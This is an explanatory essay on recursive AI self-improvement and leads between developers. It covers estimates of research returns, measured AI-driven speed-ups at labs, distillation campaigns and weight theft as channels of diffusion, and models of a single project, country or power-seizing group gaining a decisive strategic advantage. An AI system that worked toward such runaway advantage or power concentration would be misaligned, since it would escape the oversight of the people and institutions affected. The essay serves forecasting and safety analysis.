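Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data can't settle it. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. The first version is fragile too. When they calculated computing prices differently, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

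In a middle case, research output is proportional to labor raised to one power times computing raised to another, with the two powers adding up to 1. Fixed hardware then slows the loop without capping it. Only labor feeds back, so the effective return is r multiplied by labor's power, and it must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill considered a power of about two thirds for computing, which leaves one third for labor, so r would have to exceed about 3. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used a power of 0.55 for labor, which would require an r above about 1.8. Of the central estimates in the table, only the 1.89 for language models exceeds 1.8, and none exceeds 3.

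People who expect a software explosion reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so the compute bottleneck should loosen as software improves. Whitfill and Wu's second version already accounts for this. Better algorithms also let a company train a more capable leading model on the same chips, and if experiments have to keep up with that model, those chips can still run only the same number of experiments.

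A better reply is that researchers don't always need large experiments. If they can predict a full-sized result from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep reducing the need for chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing such questions, for instance by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

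### Measurements from inside the laboratories

By 2026, researchers also had data from a period when AI was doing a significant amount of research. Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large chunks of the work, under closer direction, in more than 90% of cases, but it did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

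The index covers 378 kinds of task, weighted by the time staff spend on each. It therefore measures how much of the work AI handles, not how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Other figures come closer to measuring speed, but they differ widely. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But coding is only part of research, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code would imply that a researcher's total output had somewhat more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise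 as the old. He presented this as his own view and noted that colleagues disagreed.

METR based the near-doubling it found at Anthropic on the models themselves, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Its best estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 was a factor of 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

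Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers would buy more compute for this purpose. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labor without adding compute raises the pace of progress by only 46%. Using that formula, Tadepalli estimates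 that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to an October report described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true if AI contributes heavily to progress that would otherwise have slowed. But Kavukcuoglu was giving his opinion about the causes of progress, while the October report measured its pace.

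In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast concerns how soon AI might do all the research, and what would happen afterwards depends on r.

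### Which side of 1?

None of these measurements is an estimate of r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the initial speed-up, when AI first takes over research, from the returns, r, that determine whether progress then accelerates or slows. A laboratory could double its pace once and then slow down again because r is 0.7, while another could start with a small speed-up that keeps growing. Telling these cases apart requires repeated measurements, along with figures for the chips and staff each laboratory added between them.

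AI progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress across the field on three of four measures. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

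Historical estimates that count only research labor put r close to 1, more often slightly above it than below. The effective value is lower when experiments are also counted, and probably below 1 if the number of chips stays fixed. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it might have missed some. Anthropic redacted the details, along with other evidence.

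METR also considered a company that can keep adding chips, whereas a software explosion by definition happens without additional chips. Progress can therefore be very fast even with an effective r below 1, as long as the hardware supply keeps growing. Current evidence supports a real but modest feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

### A faster field and a runaway leader

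Even if r were clearly above 1, one developer would not necessarily leave the others behind. All developers benefit from the same kind of feedback, so the whole field can speed up while the gaps between them change little.

The formula for S applies to two developers, A and B, that have the same r and learn nothing from each other. The table shows B's software efficiency as a share of A's after A's has doubled ten times. In one case, B has as many chips as A, but its software starts out 10% less efficient. In the other, their software starts out equally efficient, but B has half as many chips.

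| r | B starts 10% behind | B has half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 12% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 72% | 1% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.4% |

If r is near 1, as the historical estimates suggest, a small head start stays small. When A's software has become a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start, B's is still at least 72% as efficient as A's. If r were large, the same head start would grow into a commanding lead.

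An unequal supply of chips has a much greater effect. If B has half as many chips as A, it falls far behind even at r = 0.8, where the loop is fading for both developers. B's share eventually settles at about 6% there, but keeps falling when r is 1 or more. This happens even though B's software keeps improving and A takes none of its chips.

Whether one system pulls away also depends on how long it stays faster. Suppose A and B start at the same pace, and AI doubles A's pace today and B's six months later. In those six months, A makes 12 months of progress at the old pace and B makes six. A is then ahead by six months of progress, which B can now cover in three months. If both continue at the new pace, the gap stays that size. A keeps pulling away only if its speed-up stays larger than B's.

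Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured themselves with different indexes, so Anthropic's doubling and Google DeepMind's steady progress don't establish that such a divergence has begun. Outsiders could also be slow to notice a real one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when one counts its unreleased models.

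Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions because the details could speed up other developers, which implies that rivals could copy at least part of Anthropic's speed-up. If so, B's prospects depend heavily on how much it can learn from A. The table assumes that B learns nothing from A.

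## Does what one AI learns spread to the others?

AI companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Much of the 2008 argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about how much AI projects would learn from one another in these ways. They used "locality" to mean the degree to which the gains from self-improvement stay inside one project.

### The dispute over locality

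Hanson thought that intelligence comes mostly from knowing many things, and that big general insights are rare. His post "I Heart Cyc" (in Hanson and Yudkowsky) defends a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. On this view, no team can produce more than a small part of the knowledge it needs, so teams have to trade for or copy the rest. Hanson added in "Shared AI Wins" that AIs able to exchange knowledge and parts should beat those that can't. A project that kept everything secret would therefore lose more by missing out on these exchanges than it gained by protecting its own work.

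Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about design to matter much more than a large stock of facts. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he doubted that AIs of different designs could trade what they had learned, because each would store its knowledge in its own form. A self-improving AI would also have little need to trade, since it could rewrite its own code and work out most of what it needed for itself. Its gains would therefore not spread to other AIs.

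Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which today's language models get from text. Several companies have also stayed within months of one another. The obstacle to trade that Yudkowsky described turned out to be easy to avoid, because one model can learn from text that another writes, whatever their internal designs.

Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods would matter more than facts entered by hand. The same few methods now work for language, programming and mathematics, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. But neither he nor Hanson gave much importance to computing power. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored their predictions, found the importance of computing power surprising given Yudkowsky's view.

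### Papers, people and rediscovery

Publication is the simplest way for knowledge to spread. Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and its competitors built on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its own methods for saving computing power. Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such models are called "open-weight", and models whose developers keep the weights private are called "closed".

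Companies can stop publishing whenever they like. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024 and that Meta has since moved toward closed ones. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights.

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But the leading companies also hire from their rivals, and they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for living costs. The leaders may therefore gain as much knowledge by hiring researchers as they lose when researchers leave.

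Rivals can also rediscover a method once they know it works. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training the best known of these, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

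Even if a competitor learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. It would usually have to run experiments first. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to experiment.

### Training on a rival's answers

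Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too by sending the stronger model many questions and training on the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

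Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek had used American models to train R1 and its general model V3, and that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' strategy. The advisory's list of source models for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Those two could have contributed only to later versions. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek first caught up with o1, although DeepSeek could have used older models on the list, such as GPT-4o.

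China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. American companies do it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

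How much distillation helps depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, but not tenfold.

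Others think the effect is smaller. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the distillation Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, though Moonshot and MiniMax had collected much more data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. A company that distills still needs chips to do that reinforcement learning itself.

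### Stolen weights and shared suppliers

A company that steals a rival's weights gets the finished model without training anything. Weights can leak easily once enough people have them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. But the stolen model doesn't include the rival's later improvements. The thief also needs chips to run it and can't learn from the weights alone how to train its successor.

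Suppliers spread progress even when AI companies don't copy each other. When Nvidia improves its chips, every customer's research gets faster, and companies that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them. Governments can block this route more directly than any other. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result, while DeepSeek has been moving to chips made by Huawei.

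### Why extra data buys less and less

Even without copying one another, AIs that learn from the same world may become more alike. Machine learning is inductive, meaning that a system generalizes from examples. Its error typically falls as a power of the amount of data, D:

error = E + A/D^α

E is the error that no amount of this kind of data can remove. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as data grows. If α is 0.3, halving the reducible error takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10).

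Suppose a follower has an error rate of 14%, of which 10 percentage points are irreducible. The table shows how much better a leader could do with the same learning method and more data.

| Leader's data, relative to the follower's | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4% | 14% |
| 10 times | 2% | 12% |
| 100 times | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 0.5% | 10.5% |

The leader's advantage cannot exceed the follower's reducible error, which is 4 percentage points here. If both collect ten times more data, their reducible errors halve, and so does the gap between them.

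Their predictions also have to converge. If the follower's predictions differ from the best possible ones in 4% of cases, and the leader's in 2%, the two can differ from each other in at most 6% of cases. The two systems can still have different goals, because this only limits how much they disagree about facts.

The formula assumes that both learners have the same kind of data. A leader with access to another kind, such as records of how customers use its models, may be able to lower E itself. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that contact with real-world uses has become more important to progress now that reinforcement learning dominates training. Followers can get some of this data by buying conversation logs from resellers, but the companies with the most customers see far more of it.

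Research data can be private too. A laboratory that has run thousands of experiments knows which ideas failed, but a rival that reads only its published successes would have to repeat the failures. If the leader invents a better learning method and keeps it secret, the method can also lower A or raise α, which would let the leader extend its lead with the same data.

A small difference in error rate can decide the outcome of a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that errs on 1% of steps will finish 37% of the time, while one that errs on 0.5% will finish 61% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the second AI is about 150 times as likely to finish. Trading can be similar, because the investor with the slightly better estimate takes the profit.

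Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, had this kind of uneven record. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that it fell well behind the best American models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It got to step 17 on average, while they averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two most capable models. In another test, the best models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 cases out of 41, and Kimi K3 in none.

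### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure how far a model lags behind the leaders by finding when they first reached its current level. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It has also used the index to compare Chinese and American models.

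CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison using Epoch AI's cyber index.

The most recent figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarizes them in Japanese. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days since a closed model had first reached the same score. He used a single old version of a popular index to keep the scores comparable.

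| Following models | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | Clark |
| Open-weight, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Open-weight, on release | May 2024 to December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 | HeadTopics |

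Raschka's lags are short partly because he measures them on the day the trailing model comes out, when the lag is smallest. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. By December 3, that Claude model was 93 days old and no open-weight model had done better.

The choice of tests matters even more. On Raschka's old index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. On the current version, they score 65 and 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese models' lag, which one September estimate put at three to six months, could grow to nine months.

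These measurements probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

Still, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts China only about six and a half months behind the United States, with roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power. Such a small lag would be hard to explain if Chinese companies learned nothing from American ones. But people did most of the research during this period, and chips may matter more once the AIs running on them do research too.

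### Could rivals take off together?

Spreading knowledge can speed up the whole field as well as narrow the gaps within it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for disease:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements lead to bigger ones when R is above 1 and fade when it is below. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, for instance, R is 0.75, so each round of improvement produces a weaker one. R plays much the same role as r, the returns to research, in a software intelligence explosion.

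Each developer has its own reproduction number, and other numbers measure how much each gains from the others' improvements. Together these form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole network. Suppose two blocs each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gains another 0.35 from the other's improvements. The combined number is 0.8 + 0.35 = 1.15, which is above 1, so the two blocs together could sustain a takeoff that neither could sustain alone.

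Burtsev gets the same total, about 1.15, in a scenario of global competition where each bloc's R is below 1 on its own. He derives that a network's R can exceed 1 even when no member's does, using an approximation that holds for small changes and ignores delays. But he assumes the scenario's inputs, including each bloc's R, the transfers between blocs and a one-year delay before improvements take effect. He calls these numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured them. So a joint takeoff is possible in principle, but we can't tell from this scenario how likely it is.

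He also compares this scenario with one of secretive laboratories and one of an open field in which developers share freely. The open field takes 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, the competing blocs take 4.5 and the secretive laboratories take 6.1, even though he gives the open field the least research effort. The exact number of years means little, because he calibrated the model's timing to surveys that expected human-level AI around 2050.

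A joint takeoff requires improvements to flow in both directions. If the second bloc learns from the first but gives nothing back, the combined R in the two-bloc example falls to 0.8. A follower can therefore use distillation to stay close to the leader without helping to start a takeoff. A leader whose own R is below 1 may slow itself down if it cuts off rivals whose ideas it was using, though a leader whose R is above 1 doesn't need them.

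### Will the leaks dry up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, has argued that leaks between companies will end once AIs replace human researchers. Unlike human researchers, AIs don't talk about their work at conferences or leave for better-paid jobs, and a company can keep them on its own computers.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Measure the leader's advantage, G, in doublings of ability. Let a be the number of doublings per year that the leader achieves, b the number that the follower would achieve alone, and c the rate at which copying closes the gap:

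dG/dt = (a − b) − c·G

The gap settles at G = (a − b)/c. The first row of the table has a = 4, b = 2 and c = 2. With that value of c, copying alone would halve a fixed lead in about four months.

| Case | Leader's ability divided by follower's | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 3 months |
| Copying at a quarter of the rate | 16 | 12 months |
| Both do research five times as fast, copying unchanged | 32 | 3 months |
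| No copying | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

As long as some copying continues, the follower's share of the pair's ability eventually stops falling. How small that final share is depends on how fast copying is relative to research. In the third row, the follower is still only three months behind, but the leader is 32 times as able. A follower can therefore lose most of its share even while leaks continue, if they don't speed up when research does.

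Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for knowledge that spreads when companies hire each other's staff. If AIs do the research, fewer people will know how the latest methods work, so rivals will have fewer such people to hire. Companies could also publish less, since they already hold back results that would help competitors.

It is less convincing for distillation, which requires access to a model and doesn't depend on who built it. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. But the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which was publicly available. Fable 5 came out in June, and Kimi K3 followed in July. A company can protect its best model by keeping it in-house, but it then loses income that would pay for more chips. Followers also depend less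 on closed models than they used to. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

Theft would become more rewarding, because someone who steals the weights of an AI researcher can run as many copies of it as their chips allow, while recruiting a human researcher brings only one person's knowledge. The company would have fewer people to watch, but it could lose much more in a single breach.

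Followers should also still be able to rediscover the leader's methods, because they will have AI researchers of their own. Those researchers can look for a method once they know a rival has found one, and they will search faster than people did. But they will be weaker than the leader's AI researchers and have fewer chips for experiments.

So replacing human researchers would probably weaken some of the channels through which knowledge spreads without closing them all. Deliberate restrictions may have a larger effect in the meantime. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware considers possible would come from tighter chip rules and stronger defenses against distillation, both of which were introduced while people still directed most of the research.

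## Could economic growth alone make a lead permanent?

If copying continues, a follower may stay only a few months behind the leader. But the same delay produces a larger gap when growth is faster, for whole economies as well as for AI projects. Suppose two countries follow the same path of growth, one eight months behind the other. The follower produces 39% of their combined output when output doubles every year, but only 0.4% when it doubles every month.

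The gap narrows again if the leader's growth slows. Eight months after the leader goes back to doubling once a year, the follower's share is back at 39%. If the leader stops growing, the follower catches up eight months later. The follower's loss is permanent only if the leader uses the period of fast growth to gain something that the follower can't copy afterwards.

### Leads in time and leads in ideas

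Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used the lag argument against people who expected gradual progress to keep rivals in balance. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so he put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

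In Kokotajlo's model, a leading AI project can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public ideas and keep its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it invents slightly faster than any single rival and its stock of secrets keeps growing. Kokotajlo expected the secrets to hold because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

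In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo conceded that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower discovers 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If AI raises the follower's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

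He compared the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows but the delay stays at three seconds. Public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. If it supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas, the distance grows only a little and the delay shrinks.

A country that is eight months behind today will probably stay eight months behind when everything speeds up if each country does its own research. If both draw mostly on the same discoveries, the ratio of their abilities stays roughly constant and the lag shrinks. Even so, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

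### Could the leading country outgrow the world?

Davidson asked a similar question about whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumed that developers had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), including robots able to do physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output. Growth would become super-exponential, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones.

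In one of Davidson's examples, two countries are on the same growth path and the leader produces 50% more. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He then considers four objections that apply even if it does.

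Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72% of the world total. The same increase would give China two thirds.

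Britain is a weak precedent for this, because its share of world output rose only from 1% to 8% over four centuries. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, project a much smaller change. In the stronger of their two AI scenarios, the United States produces 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. They model AI as a faster rise in the share of income that goes to capital. Davidson's case, by contrast, depends heavily on growth that keeps accelerating. A bloc would have an easier start than a single country, though, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

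No country can make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to reinvent the machines of the Dutch company ASML, among many other things. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and if its economy was soon doubling every year or faster, it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to negotiate better terms.

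This assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader lost three quarters and the others lost half, the leader's share would fall from 60% to 43%, and it could no longer outgrow them. Countries that supply irreplaceable parts could therefore have considerable power over a leader with a much larger economy.

Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that growth alone could make a lead permanent. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. Buying the leader's technology also helps a country learn to make it, so to prevent diffusion, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making sales that benefit both sides.

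Suppose American companies lead in AI. Most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries, so the companies can earn a great deal by selling AI services there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. Germany would then have the robots and could use them to build more. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German factory might also keep most of the profit.

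The last objection is that the winners would set a precedent that could be used against some of them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

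He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending its chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also outgrow the world. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leading country or bloc below 90% of world output, and he deliberately leaves out military intervention by the countries falling behind.

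### Catch-up after the Industrial Revolution

Economists once expected poor countries to catch up with rich ones almost automatically. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicted that poor countries would grow faster because capital would flow to them (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, *We Were Wrong About Convergence*, 2026). For a long time, rich countries grew faster instead. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates that Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

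Historians call the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second one, but adds that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. The comparison covers only AI that still needs human workers. The Council largely leaves AGI out of its analysis because AI able to do every human task would lead to a very different world.

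Its figures also show that an economy can lose share without losing resources. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, although its economy grew over that period.

Wages help explain why new machines spread slowly. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. The same robot loses money in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models this with a cost of automation that falls steadily and poorer countries that follow richer ones with a fixed lag. If the cost halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labor automates about ten years later.

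In Latham-Proença's central scenario, rich countries take 15 years to automate fully and developing countries follow ten years behind. Average incomes in the developing countries end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Those countries still grow, and Latham-Proença expects the takeoff to benefit everyone eventually.

A country can get a technology early and still use it little. Coefficient Giving cites evidence that poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones, while the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. A follower with a copy of the leader's best model may lack the power stations, factories and trained managers to make much use of it.

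### Could a small country or one company do it?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson expected too much from the spread of technology to other countries. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, he argued, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, and that a copier starts with clues the inventor didn't have. They turned out to be imagining different situations, since Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that others had AI about six months behind the leader's or could buy the leader's.

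Kokotajlo believed that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion six months ahead of everyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He withdrew one version of the Israeli example, in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because he thought the United States would soon catch up.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about robots. Davidson argued that software progress must eventually slow, and that followers' AI would then become roughly as good as the leader's. To make its lead permanent, the leader would need to have built most of the world's useful factories and machines before followers catch up. Kokotajlo expected this industrial growth to start earlier and go faster than Davidson did.

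In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson had already worked out what one company would need to do this. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories double every month, it finishes with $512 trillion. If they double once a year, his estimate for the period soon after AGI, it finishes with only $1.7 trillion.

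He later came to see very fast doubling as more plausible, because by then the company might have AI far better than the first AGI. But he also suggested less generous assumptions, in which the company starts with about $250 billion and has six months to grow. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's capital. To reach $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days.

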